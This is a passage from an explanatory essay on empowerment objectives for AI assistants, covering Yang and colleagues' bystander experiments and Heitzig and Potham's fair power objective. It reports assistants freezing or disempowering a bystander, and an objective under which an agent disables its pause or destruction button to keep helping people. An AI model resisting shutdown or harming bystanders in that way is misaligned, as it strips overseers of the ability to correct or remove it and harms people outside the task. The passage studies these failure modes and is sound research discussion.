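In one layout, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there. An assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved it, so the count includes failures to help as well as active harm. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the version that served the user's goal repeatedly froze her, perhaps because her movements got in the way. The version that raised the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to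 stop her.

Of the two assistants, the goal-inferring one is closer to a Bayesian agent. It disempowered the bystander at least as often as the other in every row, though the difference was clear only in the last two. Knowing the user's goal better does not protect someone the reward leaves out. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment, it raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the user-only version had lowered it. In the rest it made no significant difference, and the user earned less reward.

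### Counting everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that covers everyone from the start. For each person $h$ and possible goal $g$, they estimate $C_h^g$, the discounted probability that she will achieve the goal given how people actually behave. With the setting they favour, her power in bits is

$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g \big(C_h^g\big)^2.$$

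If the tenant is sure of achieving any of four goals, she has 2 bits, and if breaking the cabinet leaves her with two of them, she has 1. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options, so four goals that she has only an even chance of achieving give her 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham then combine people's power in a way that protects whoever has the least. At suitable settings, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can make up for taking the other's last bit. This would stop an assistant from sacrificing a bystander's last options for its user's convenience, provided that the designers include the bystander in the calculation.

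An agent with this objective may delay an irreversible action so that a person can correct a mistake. In one example, a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. If the agent obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.891. If it asks her once to confirm, and starts again when the two answers differ, that chance rises to 0.964. Asking twice lowers it to 0.958, so the agent asks once.

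The same objective only partly keeps the agent open to correction. In a simple model where people have more power with the agent's help, Heitzig and Potham show that the agent will usually leave its pause button working. It will disable the button if people are too likely to press it or would lose too much help. For most settings it also disables a button that would destroy it, because people would lose its help permanently. An agent that protects people's options instead of its own therefore has no need to resist shutdown for the sake of its own options, but it may resist in order to keep helping people. Heitzig and Potham do not regard this as clearly undesirable, but it is a serious drawback for designers who want to be able to remove a faulty agent. So far they have analysed the objective only in small models.

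### What would make these terms redundant

A fully Bayesian agent would not need a separate term for other people's options if

- its reward counted the interests of everyone it might affect, with weights the designers would accept;
- its prior covered what each of them might want, and gave the truth enough weight;
- its model predicted how they would use their options, including their mistakes;
- its reward included any value they place on making their own choices.

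For the tenant with a one-in-four chance of needing the cabinet, such an agent would reach the threshold of 8.3 by itself. Adding the charge of 5 would raise the threshold to 11.05 and bring back the double counting. Similarly, Ellis and colleagues describe a person's empowerment as a proxy for her reward function, so an agent that already has the right beliefs about her reward gains nothing from the proxy.

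Between these extremes, Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the equal sum over possible goals with an average under a prior that the agent updates as it observes people. The agent would protect a wide range of options while it knew little, and give less weight to options that nobody was likely to want as it learned more.

The last condition in the list is easy to overlook. Suppose the robot always arranges the tenant's tools exactly as she would have arranged them. A reward based only on where the tools end up is no lower, but her choices no longer affect the result, so her empowerment over the arrangement is zero. If she minds, the designers have to include that in the reward, because learning which arrangement she prefers won't add it.

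People's ability to correct the agent is a harder case. An agent that is certain of a wrong goal expects no benefit from correction, even if its reward is meant to include everyone's interests. A penalty for disabling the off-switch would be redundant only if the designers could rely on the agent's prior and reward, and they install the switch because either could be wrong.
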